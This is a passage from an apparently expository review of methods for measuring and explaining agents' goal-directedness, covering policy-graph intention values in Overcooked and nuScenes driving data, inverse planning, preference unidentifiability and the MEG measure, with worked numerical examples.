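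The main weakness of the measure is R_able, which depends on the model trying hard in the short tests. In one published example, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block three times, averaged the results and stopped, although it could have taken more measurements without penalty. If it also measured each block three times when building a tower, it could score close to 1 despite making little effort in either task. The score may therefore be too high for a model that never makes much effort. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume short tasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones.

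A low score is also ambiguous, because planning is a separate ability and a model may fail to combine skills that it has. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always understood what to do, but in three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, which would compete with measuring everything ten times. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that strongly pursues brevity will score low. Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs that the model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This mostly affected the smaller models, and some of those runs may have been the clearest failures to pursue the goal.

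*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem by looking inside the model. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal on text maps of up to 15 by 15 squares. All of its moves on open maps were optimal, compared with only 66.6% of its moves in mazes. The likelier explanation for the difference is that mazes are harder, but judged by behaviour alone, the model would seem less committed to the goal in a maze.

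Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activations, as an estimate of how the model represented it. The network identified about 70 to 75% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures come from an imprecise internal map, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

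Some of that agreement is probably luck. On an open map, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so a wrong move has a good chance of being right on any slightly different map. In a maze, usually only one direction is right. Consistent with this, the reconstructed maps explained 88.4% of wrong moves on the most open maps that had any, and 37.4% in mazes. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real map slightly better than the reconstructed one. When the researchers altered the activations to shift the model's position or the goal, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, so it isn't clear that the model was using the information they had decoded.

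In another of their experiments, the model made errors that a blurred map doesn't obviously explain. They added a key with no door for it to open. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its few wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games that keys are worth collecting.

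## From a score to an explanation

People who ask what a robot is doing want an explanation in words rather than a probability. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore use intention values to answer three questions: what the agent intends to do, how it will do it, and why it would take a particular action. Each answer comes from a short calculation on the policy graph.

### What, how and why

To answer "What do you intend to do?", the procedure lists every desire whose intention value in the current state is at or above a commitment threshold set by the person asking. With a threshold of 0.5, the parcel robot's answer in the hall is "deliver", because its value there is 0.54. Raising the threshold to 0.6 doesn't change the robot's behavior, but the robot then has no intention in the hall and acquires one on entering the parcel room, where the value is 0.9.

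Two procedures can answer the question "How do you plan to fulfil it?" The simpler one compares every state that has followed the current state in the log, moves to the one with the highest intention value, and repeats this until it reaches a state where the agent could fulfil the desire. For the parcel robot, this gives "go left, then deliver". In one Overcooked example, an agent held an empty dish in front of a pot of finished soup, and its intention value for delivering soup was 0.82. The answer was to interact with the pot, go right, go down and interact again. It also listed the predicates each step would change, such as holding soup instead of a dish.

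This procedure always picks the best possible next state, however unlikely. The parcel robot's answer therefore leaves out the dead end, and it would be the same in the harder building, where going left fails four times out of five. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that the answer is partial, and offer a second procedure that samples paths at random according to the recorded frequencies. A path succeeds if it reaches a state where the agent can fulfil the desire, and fails if the intention value drops below the threshold. From the hall, about 60% of paths would succeed, 15% would fail at the dead end and 25% would fail at the charger. The 60% is higher than the intention value because a path counts as a success once it reaches the door of the parcel room, even though the robot sometimes leaves without delivering.

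For "Why would you take this action?", the procedure compares the average intention value after the action with the value before it:

Change(a) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) · I_d(s′) − I_d(s), summed over the next states s′

In the hall, going left gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.54 = +0.18, and going right gives 0 − 0.54 = −0.54, so the robot goes left "in order to deliver". The procedure classes an action as unintentional if it helps none of the intentions attributed to the agent, but that label depends on this graph and this list of desires. The robot's right turns would be classed as unintentional, but might not be if an observer added a desire to charge.

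The published formula needs a small correction for actions that directly fulfil a desire. A delivery ends the episode and the intention value is then 0, so delivering would score 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, as if it worked against the desire to deliver. Counting a fulfilled desire as 1 changes the score to 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, which correctly shows that delivering serves the desire.

### Habits and gambles

Weighted by how often the robot makes each choice, the two changes in the hall cancel out: 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × (−0.54) = 0. This happens in every state, because the intention value is already an average over what the agent tends to do there. (Reinforcement learning uses the same difference, computed from rewards, under the name *advantage*.)

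As a result, the more reliably an agent takes an action, the less the action seems to achieve. A robot that always went left would have an intention value of 0.72 in the hall, and going left would change it by 0.72 − 0.72 = 0. It would therefore seem to have less reason to go left than a robot that did so less reliably. Similarly, the procedure's explanation for why the Overcooked agent would interact with the pot was that this had a 99% chance of raising the intention to deliver by 0.01. Filling the dish was essential to the delivery, but the agent was so likely to do it that the intention value already included it.

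When the average change in the intention value is not positive, the procedure applies a second test, which measures how likely the action is to raise the value and by how much. The robot that always goes left has an 80% chance of raising it from 0.72 to 0.9 and a 20% chance of lowering it to 0. A listener learns more from these two possibilities than from the average change of zero, so explaining a risky action requires the chance of a gain as well as the expected change.

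Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues motivate the second test with a lottery, which people enter to win money although they will probably lose. But their procedure would not apply the test to this example, because it covers only desires at or above the commitment threshold, and a one-in-a-million chance of winning is far below any sensible threshold. Buying the ticket would therefore count as unintentional. The intention quotient handles this case better because it would be 1 for a person who always buys a ticket, although the scope of agency would be close to zero.

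The second test is also lenient. Suppose that turning right led to the parcel room 20% of the time and to the charger otherwise. The hall's value would then be 0.585. Turning right would lower it by 0.405 on average, but would have a 20% chance of raising it by 0.315. The procedure could therefore explain a right turn as a gamble on delivering, without explaining why the robot didn't turn left, which was the better bet.

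### Why "why not?" is harder

The natural follow-up is "Why didn't you go left?" Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest asking "why would you?" about both actions and comparing the answers. For the parcel robot, the probability of delivery is 0.72 after going left and 0 after going right. This difference doesn't shrink when the robot has a strong habit, but the comparison requires records of both actions.

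Even many records may not be enough to produce a correct explanation. Suppose the left corridor is sometimes blocked, and the robot goes right when it sees the blockage from the hall. If no predicate describes the blockage, the graph will show that left turns usually succeed, because the robot turned left only when the corridor was clear. Someone who asks about a right turn the robot made when the corridor was blocked will be told that going left would have led to a delivery 72% of the time, even though it would have failed on that occasion.

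The frequencies in a policy graph describe what happened when the agent chose an action. To answer a "why not?" question, we need to know what would have happened if the agent had chosen that action on an occasion when it chose another. The frequencies may not apply to that occasion, since the agent may have chosen differently because the circumstances were different. Answering the question therefore requires causal knowledge, which could come from a model of how the blockage affects both the robot's choice and the result, or from an experiment that makes the robot go left at random moments. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues make the same point and treat such questions as beyond what policy graphs can answer.

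### Interpretability and reliability

Two numbers summarize how well a policy graph explains an agent overall. *Interpretability* is the share of time the agent spends in states where it has at least one attributed intention. *Reliability* is the average intention value in those states, so it estimates how often an attributed intention will be fulfilled. Both can also be computed for a single desire.

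The parcel robot makes 62.5% of its decisions in the hall and 37.5% in the parcel room, and this split affects how the threshold changes the two numbers.

| Commitment threshold | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.54 | 100% | 0.625 × 0.54 + 0.375 × 0.9 = 0.675 |
| Above 0.54, up to 0.9 | 37.5% | 0.9 |
| Above 0.9 | 0% | Undefined |

A low threshold gives an explanation for almost everything the robot does, but many of the explanations name a delivery the robot never makes. A high threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest plotting the reliability of the explanations against the share of behaviour explained for many thresholds, then choosing a point on the curve. They use a threshold of 0.5 for their main results.

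Reliability and interpretability are both easier to raise than their names suggest. Reliability can't fall below the threshold because it averages only values at or above it. It is also a prediction computed from the graph, not a count of intentions the agent went on to fulfil, so any fault in the predicates affects it. Interpretability, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out, goes up whenever the observer adds another desire to the list, so an observer with a long enough list could attribute an intention to anything.

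### Cooks, partners and a random agent

The Overcooked study covered five kitchens. In each, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues used two pairs of agents. The agents in one pair were trained together by reinforcement learning. The other pair had an agent that imitated human players and an agent trained to work with it. For comparison, they also paired a trained agent with one that chose its actions at random. They tested three desires: to put an onion in an empty pot, to add an onion to a pot that already had one, and to deliver soup.

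The best result came from the kitchen divided in two by a counter. With a threshold of 0.5, one of the agents trained together had an attributed intention 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%. The graph behind these figures also passed the test of running a copy: with a copy of the agent based on the graph, the pair lost only about 20 points out of 395. The agent on the other side of the counter had no attributed intentions, because it could reach neither a pot nor the delivery point. It helped its partner by passing onions and dishes across, but the list did not include that job.

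In a cramped kitchen with a single pot, one agent in each pair mostly cooked and the other mostly delivered. The agents that delivered had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, although those intentions were very reliable. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say these agents seemed idle for most of the episode. Because the analysis included only these three desires, waiting for soup or keeping out of a partner's way would look like idleness.

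In another kitchen, the same analysis showed that the agent trained to work with the human imitator had learned nothing useful. It never reached a state where it could fulfil any of the desires, and its partner did all the work. This wasn't apparent from the pair's average score of about 102 points, which looks respectable.

The random agent also had high reliability, but its attributed intentions occurred only in states that made up less than 0.1% of its time, at most about 600 steps in the whole log. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues explain that in these states, random actions eventually fulfil a desire. Some of the values may also be flukes from states that the agent visited only once. An agent with no purpose can therefore have "reliable" intentions, because the threshold selects the few moments at which it is likely to succeed. High reliability means little unless the attributed intentions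 cover a good share of the agent's time, and it's worth running a random agent in the same environment to see what chance alone produces.

### Looking at the stretches without an explanation

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also use the graph to find behaviour that needs a closer look. They plot the agent's intention values over an episode and search for stretches in which no desire reaches the threshold, or in which an intention value is high but the desire goes unfulfilled. They tried this on the agent that depended on the human imitator for supplies in the divided kitchen.

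Between about step 200 and step 280, the method attributed no intention to the agent. Both pots were full of soup, so the only useful task left was to deliver it. The agent needed a dish for that, but its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead. The agent's intention value fell because of what its partner did, and nothing here shows that the agent had stopped trying.

From about step 300, the agent held soup near the delivery point but did not deliver it. It kept turning back and forth and trying to interact with an onion on the counter. The log contained no such state, so the graph had no intention value for it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to clear onions off the counter, which normally helped, and had never encountered one there while holding soup. They used the graph to decide where to look, then worked out this explanation by watching the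 agent. It is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by placing an onion there in other episodes.

### Real driving scenes

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nuScenes, a public collection of short recordings from a car with cameras and other sensors on city streets. The paper treats the car as an autonomous vehicle, but people were driving it. In principle, this makes nuScenes a better test than Overcooked, because drivers have intentions and can report them, but the recordings contain no such reports.

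Montese and colleagues used 830 scenes of about 20 seconds each, with two frames per second. They described each frame with eleven features, including speed, steering, position in the lane, and whether there was a crosswalk, a traffic light, a stop sign or a pedestrian ahead. These features can combine in 122,880 ways, but the scenes contain only about 33,000 frames. Since the data did not label the driver's actions, the researchers used thresholds on speed, acceleration and steering to sort them into types such as "brake" and "accelerate while turning right".

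The safe desires included keeping to the lane, turning, changing lanes, and slowing down for lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The unsafe ones included ignoring a stop sign and ignoring pedestrians. Unlike in Overcooked, the agent could fulfill each desire with any of several actions. The table gives the results for a threshold of 0.5.

| Desires | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
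| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

Montese and colleagues conclude that the method makes much of the car's behaviour interpretable. But most of the 75.7% comes from keeping to the lane. A car that is moving forward in its lane and isn't about to turn fulfils this desire whether it goes straight, accelerates or brakes. So "to keep to the lane" applies to nearly all ordinary driving and doesn't explain why the driver braked instead of accelerating. The desires that would explain such a choice were attributed far less often; the 1% for pedestrians at crosswalks, for example, comes to less than three minutes of driving.

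The figures for unsafe driving are also doubtful, because a desire counts as fulfilled as soon as the driver takes one matching action, and the frames are half a second apart. A driver who holds a steady speed for one frame near a stop sign and then brakes to a halt has fulfilled both the desire to ignore the sign and the desire to stop for it. This may be why, in the daytime scenes, an intention to ignore a stop sign was attributed more often (3.6% of the time) than an intention to stop for one (2.6%). The desires concerning pedestrians have the same flaw, which makes it doubtful that unsafe intentions towards them were "dangerously fulfilled in most cases", as Montese and colleagues write. For stop signs, defining the unsafe desire as passing the sign without having stopped would avoid the flaw, though the state would then have to record whether the car had stopped.

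In the table, adding the unsafe desires to the safe ones raised interpretability by only 0.3 percentage points, which is another sign that the two groups overlap. So for nearly all of the 6.2%, the car had a safe and an unsafe intention at once. For example, it might stay in lane while passing a stop sign.

Comparing graphs for different conditions showed that at night the car never had an intention to stop for a stop sign or to ignore one. Montese and colleagues list several possible causes, including weaknesses in the car's vision, wrong labels, and night recordings from areas without stop signs. Weak vision is unlikely, because the positions of the signs came from a map. Every action near a stop sign fulfils one desire or the other, so at least one of the two intentions would have reached 0.5 in any such state. Both can be zero only if the night graph contains no driving near a stop sign,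 which suggests that the recordings were made in areas without stop signs or that the map has gaps.

They also examined a single scene, the source of the example in which a car brakes as another vehicle merges into its path. The car was moving into the lane on its left when the other vehicle cut in without signalling. At frame 14, before this happened, the answer to "what do you intend?" was that the car intended to keep to its lane, with a value of 0.993. At frame 20, when the car had almost stopped across the lane line, the answer was that it intended to change to the lane on the right, with a value of 0.589. The car actually waited and then completed its move to the left.

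The "why" question produced an even less convincing answer. The explanation for braking at frame 20 was that it served a change to the left lane, because it had a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Accelerating to the right had a 20% chance of raising the intention to change to the right lane by 0.411, so by this measure the driver had chosen badly. The obvious purpose, not hitting the other vehicle, was missing from the list of desires, as Montese and colleagues acknowledge. *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Montese, 2024) had included desires to avoid obstacles, so the method can represent them. Still, the procedure returned the best explanation on the list without indicating that it was a poor one, and a reader without the video might have believed it.

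The procedure's explanation of how the car planned to get back to keeping its lane was a six-step plan that steered right four times, which isn't what the driver did. The plan combines the most favourable transitions from any of the 830 scenes, so it shows one way cars in the data could have got there rather than what this driver planned.

The plot of intentions over the same scene was more useful. The intention to move left appeared after the manoeuvre, and Montese and colleagues investigated and found that part of a lane divider was missing from the map. As in Overcooked, the method worked well for finding oddities that people could then investigate.

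### The ladder of intentions

Someone who asks why a car braked may have further questions even after getting a correct answer. If the driver braked to avoid a collision, they might ask why that mattered more than changing lanes. In 2026, Gimenez-Abalos and other researchers proposed a "ladder of intentions" to organize such questions. Montese describes the ladder as dividing an agent into levels, each containing the causes of the one below.

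| What needs explaining | Question about causes | Question about the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| An action | Why did the agent choose it? | Why did it believe the action would fulfil its policy or plan? |
| A policy or plan | Why was the agent following it? | Why did it believe the policy would fulfil its desires? |
| An intention | Why did the agent form it? | Why did it believe the intention satisfied its priorities? |

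The designer's intentions are at the top of the ladder. The ladder is meant to apply to agents whether a programmer wrote their goals into the code or training produced their behaviour.

Montese places most older methods on the lowest level, since they explain an action by the features of the situation that influenced it. Policy graphs with intentions reach the second level because they relate the agent's actions to its desires. Her current work aims at the third, where an explanation would have to cover several intentions and show which took priority. At every level, the column on beliefs concerns the agent's own expectations, which policy graphs still lack because they contain only the observer's estimates.

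Montese also asks whether reliable explanations of this kind are always possible for agents built on language models. She doubts that there is a dependable causal link between such a model's inputs and outputs that could support an explanation in terms of purpose.

### What people make of purposes

None of these results show whether the explanations help anyone. The best evidence in this field on how people react to purposes in explanations comes from *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*. However, its two surveys used explanations written by people, not by a program.

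In the first survey, each participant watched seven short animations of traffic seen from above and wrote what the blue car did, why it took those actions to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Half the participants were told that the car drove itself. In the second survey, other people rated the last three kinds of answer for how satisfying, complete and detailed they were, and for how well they helped the reader judge when to trust the car.

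Writers mentioned purposes even when nobody had asked for them. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 38% contained phrases such as "waited to" or "in order to". Of the rated answers, 73% combined at least two kinds of explanation.

People rated answers about the car's goal slightly higher than answers about what would have changed its behaviour. But they rated answers about how the situation had influenced the car just as highly as those about its goal, so asking writers for a purpose had no advantage over asking for a cause. The ratings of content give stronger evidence that people prefer explanations that mention a purpose. The more an answer seemed to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions, the better people rated it, whichever question the writer had been answering. This predicted the ratings better than any other feature the study measured. However, the same people judged both content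 and quality, so part of the link could be due to readers seeing more purpose in explanations they already liked.

Whether the writer believed the car drove itself had no detectable effect on the ratings or on how much purpose readers saw. This supports the view that people are willing to describe machines in terms of goals. It is weaker evidence about what readers prefer, because the rating questions always called the car self-driving, and nobody rated the same explanations as accounts of a human driver.

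The results for trust were weak. Answers about the car's goal scored only slightly higher than answers about what would have changed its behaviour, and the difference could have been zero. Readers also reported only whether they *felt* able to judge when to trust the car. A satisfying but false explanation can produce that feeling, and the study did not test whether their trust was justified.

The same paper reviews earlier research in which explanations did improve people's predictions of what a system would do. The most effective explanations described what would have changed the decision. In one experiment, an algorithm judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, and an explanation might say that the person would have been under the limit after three units. Such systems are much simpler than a car in traffic, so the advantage may not carry over. If it does, policy graphs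 would be at a disadvantage, because explaining what would have changed a decision requires the same causal knowledge as answering "why not?".

Neither the Overcooked study nor the driving study showed its explanations to users, and Montese and colleagues propose studying trust among non-experts in future work. In a useful version of that study, people would predict the agent's next action with and without explanations, some of which would be wrong, such as the one for braking at frame 20. If the explanations made people more confident in their predictions but no more accurate, they would be creating unwarranted trust in the agent.

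## Comparing rival goals as explanations of the same behaviour

Intention values and intention quotients score one proposed goal at a time. To find out which goal the parcel robot is pursuing, an observer can instead compare several goals and pick the one that best explains its choices.

### Inverse planning

Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another by running this process in reverse, from actions to goals. Their model uses Bayes' rule:

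P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) · P(goal | environment)

The *prior* is the probability the observer gave a goal before seeing any actions. The *likelihood* is the probability that an agent with that goal would act as this one did. The observer multiplies the two for each goal and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Calculating the likelihood requires an assumption about how agents pursue goals. Baker and colleagues assume that an agent chooses better actions more often, but not always:

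P(a | s, goal) ∝ exp(β · value of a for that goal)

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and when β is high, it almost always chooses the best action.

Suppose the robot goes left once and the observer sets β to 2. If the robot wants to deliver the parcel, going left is worth 0.8 (assuming it makes the best choice afterwards) and going right is worth 0, so it would go left with probability e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + 1) = 0.83. If it wants to charge straight away, going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 1, so it would go left with probability 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.12. With equal priors, the probability that the robot wants to deliver the parcel is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.12) = 0.87.

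Now the observer adds a third goal, reaching the dead end. Going left is worth 0.2 for that goal and going right is worth 0, so a robot with this goal would go left with probability 0.60. If the three goals start out equally likely, the dead end gets a probability of 0.39 and the parcel's probability falls to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.12 + 0.60) = 0.54, even though the robot's behaviour has not changed.

Assuming a more reliable robot doesn't help distinguish the parcel from the dead end, because left is the best move for both. As β rises, the parcel's probability approaches 0.5. If the observer instead gives the dead end a prior of 1% and splits the rest equally among the other goals, the parcel's probability is 0.86. But that result relies on the observer's opinion that robots rarely want to reach dead ends, and the left turn is not evidence for that opinion.

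The wording of a goal also matters. If the robot only wants to end up at the charger eventually, going left is also worth 0.8 for that goal, since the robot can leave the parcel room and charge. In the comparison with two goals, the parcel's probability then drops from 0.87 to 0.67. Baker and colleagues add a small penalty for every step, so that such detours count against a goal.

One advantage of this comparison over the intention value is that bad luck doesn't affect the result. If the left turn happens to end in the dead end, the parcel goal still gets 0.54, because the chance of that accident is the same whichever goal the robot had. The result does depend on the environment. In the harder building, where going left reaches the parcel room only one time in five, the parcel goal gets 0.39 and the dead-end goal 0.54, provided that the robot knows these odds.

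### Guessing where an alien is going

Baker and colleagues tested their model against human judgement. In the first experiment, which used 99 different animations, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked places, A, B and C. The instructions described each dot as an intelligent alien heading for a goal. A wall stood in the way, sometimes solid and sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each marked place was to be the goal.

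The viewers considered routes the alien could have taken but didn't. When it went around a wall with a gap, they soon judged goal B unlikely, because the short way to B led through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same path was not evidence against B.

In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four trips and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between people's average answers and the predictions of four models, which differ in the goals they allow.

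| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the alien last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best correlations are very high, but the rule of thumb in the last row, which uses only the latest move, did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment. The difference came mainly from a few animations in which the latest moves fitted A and B equally well. If the alien had earlier gone round a wall with a gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb gave them about the same rating.

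No model was best in all three experiments, and the best-fitting β, which sets how erratic the agent is assumed to be, ranged from 0.5 to 5. So inverse planning predicts people's judgements well once researchers have chosen β and the kinds of goal to allow. Someone explaining a robot's behaviour would have to make the same choices without human ratings to fit them to.

The results also measure how well the models agree with people, which doesn't show that the models are right about an agent. The dots' only goals were the destinations the researchers chose when they drew the paths. The models assumed that every dot had a goal, so even for a dot drifting at random, the probabilities of the possible goals would have added up to 1. Baker and colleagues point out that in real life people often have to work out whether something is an intentional agent, and they were extending their model to do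 the same.

### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

The assumption that agents prefer better actions matters more than it seems to. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped it to study whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people are often irrational. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner* that turns the reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy.

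Take a robot that always goes left and always delivers. At least three different agents would behave like this:

| Reward for a delivery | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 | Does whatever earns the most |
| −1 | Does whatever earns the least |
| 0 | Follows a fixed rule: go left, then deliver |

The first robot's goal is to deliver. The second robot's goal is not to deliver, but it always chooses the worst action for that goal. The third robot has no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same problem arises for every policy, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that policy.

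The original parcel robot shows a milder version of this. It goes left 75% of the time, and the formula with β can match that figure exactly for three goals. The robot could want parcels and be rather careless (β = 1.37), want the dead end and be careful (β = 5.5), or want the charger and tend to choose the worse action (β = −1.1).

The usual way out is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Their argument against this way out has three steps:

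- Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A fixed rule with no reward is little more than the policy written down, so it is among the simplest.
- Turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. The two are therefore about equally simple.
- The pair that people would consider correct is probably more complex than the fixed rule, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail.

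Armstrong and Mindermann prove versions of the first two steps, assuming the programming language is reasonable. In a contrived language, the correct pair could have the shortest name. They argue for the third step but do not prove it. One of their examples is the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A full account of someone's planner would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and the same person can change their mind about them.

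For learned agents, a fixed rule is easier to dismiss as a rival explanation than the opposite goal. If a robot delivers parcels in a thousand different buildings, a rule that lists its moves would be very long. A short program for the same behaviour would probably have to work out the way to the parcel in each building, and then it is debatable whether the robot "wants nothing". The explanation that the robot hates delivering and always fails to avoid it needs no such list.

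All three robots behave identically, so an observer who only wants to predict them can ignore the difference. The difference matters if something about the robot changes. For example, the second robot would stop delivering if an engineer replaced its planner with one that worked properly. The difference also matters to a machine that tries to help people. Drawing on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann show that without assumptions about rationality, whatever such a machine does, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

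### What can narrow the choice

The most direct reply is to assume some rationality, as Baker and colleagues do. A positive β rules out the robot that always does the opposite of what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that something like this is needed. They call such assumptions "normative" because observation alone can't supply them, and they infer that people must share some, since people often agree about what others want. They object to the specific assumption that mistakes are random. People repeat the same mistakes, and a model based on random mistakes will misclassify a repeated mistake as a preference. For example, a robot whose steering pulls to the left will seem to prefer whatever is on its left.

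Another way to separate rival goals is to watch the agent in different environments. If someone moves the parcel room to the right of the hall and leaves the dead end on the left, a robot that now goes right is probably not looking for dead ends. If an agent were perfectly rational, watching it in enough different environments would reveal its reward function, apart from the function's scale and an added constant. But a robot with the opposite reward and the opposite planner would behave the same way in every building. New environments help an observer who already assumes some rationality to choose between goals, but they cannot justify that assumption.

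Knowing how an agent was trained can also help an observer choose between rival goals. Observers often have this knowledge for learned agents, but much less so for people. Training by reward strengthens the actions that earned reward, so it would be very strange for it to produce an agent that wanted the opposite and always failed to get it. The second robot in the table is therefore extremely unlikely, even though it fits the observed behaviour.

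Knowing the training reward isn't enough to determine what goal an agent learned. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their CoinRun agent for reaching a coin, but it learned to run to the right. The training reward is best treated as a strong prior about the agent's goal, which behaviour in new situations can overturn. Someone with only a log of behaviour may not know the reward at all.

### How much better than chance?

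A probability of 0.87 for the parcel means that the parcel is a better explanation than the charger, but both could be poor. A natural benchmark is an agent with no goal that acts at random. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) as the improvement over this benchmark. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For a proposed goal, in a Markov decision process,

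MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log P_β(a | s) − log(1 / number of actions)], summed over the agent's decisions

P_β is the predicted behaviour of an agent with that goal. MacDermott and colleagues derive it by finding the most random policy that achieves a given level of success, hence the name "maximum entropy". The result has the same exponential form as before, but its action values also account for randomness in later choices. Because the formula uses the β that predicts best, a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 does not change the score, because β shrinks to compensate.

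In one example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

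The parcel robot's choice in the hall scores 0.75 · log(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 · log(0.25 / 0.5) = 0.13 for each of the three goals, because some β fits each goal exactly. For the charger, that β is negative. MEG gives the same score for reliably avoiding an outcome as for reliably pursuing it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could distinguish the two.

The choice in the parcel room is more informative. If that room is scored alone, delivering 90% of the time scores 0.37 for delivery. The score for the whole task would be slightly different, because MEG uses a single β for both rooms. The dead end scores 0, because the robot can't get there from the parcel room, and no agent can be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. Avoiding the charger also scores 0.37.

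MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and each time scored an agent that followed the best policy.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best reward a search could find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
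| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal region grows, because more policies would do well by accident. The last column shows the score for the reward a neural network found when it searched for the one that best predicted the agent's behaviour. This score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so "reach the nearest squares" predicted its path better than the reward it was optimizing. The most predictive goal is therefore not necessarily the one the designer set.

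In the first row, the reward found by the search scored lower than the true reward, although the best reward should score at least as high. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search gives only a lower bound, and here it evidently missed a better reward.

A second experiment made the agent act at random part of the time. With 10% random actions, the score for the true reward was only 2.4. This seems low for an agent that did the right thing at least nine times out of ten. It is probably because, under the model, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, whereas this agent was just as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. MEG can therefore be very low for an agent with a clear goal if its mistakes don't follow the model's pattern.

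MEG also depends heavily on which goals researchers consider. Any agent that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, so researchers have to exclude such goals. If they don't think of the right goal, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

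They also prove that if an agent's decisions can affect an outcome only through some earlier step, the agent will score at least as high for the step as for the outcome. If the robot's only choice were in the hall, its MEG score for delivery could never be higher than its score for getting into the parcel room. Computing MEG also requires trying other policies in the environment, so a log of behaviour is not enough.

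### Telling a person why one goal fits better

Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, turn comparisons between goals into explanations. They start from a program that watches an agent and gives each possible goal a probability. With equal priors, the *weight of evidence* for goal g over goal g′ is

log [P(g | observations) / P(g′ | observations)]

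A positive weight favours g and a negative one favours g′. For the parcel robot with β at 2, one left turn gives the parcel a weight of log(0.83 / 0.12) = 1.94 over the charger and 0.33 over the dead end. Unlike the parcel's probability, the 1.94 does not change when the observer adds the dead end to the list of possible goals. If the robot then delivers the parcel, the weight over the dead end rises by 0.57. An explanation can therefore cite the action that counts most against each rival.

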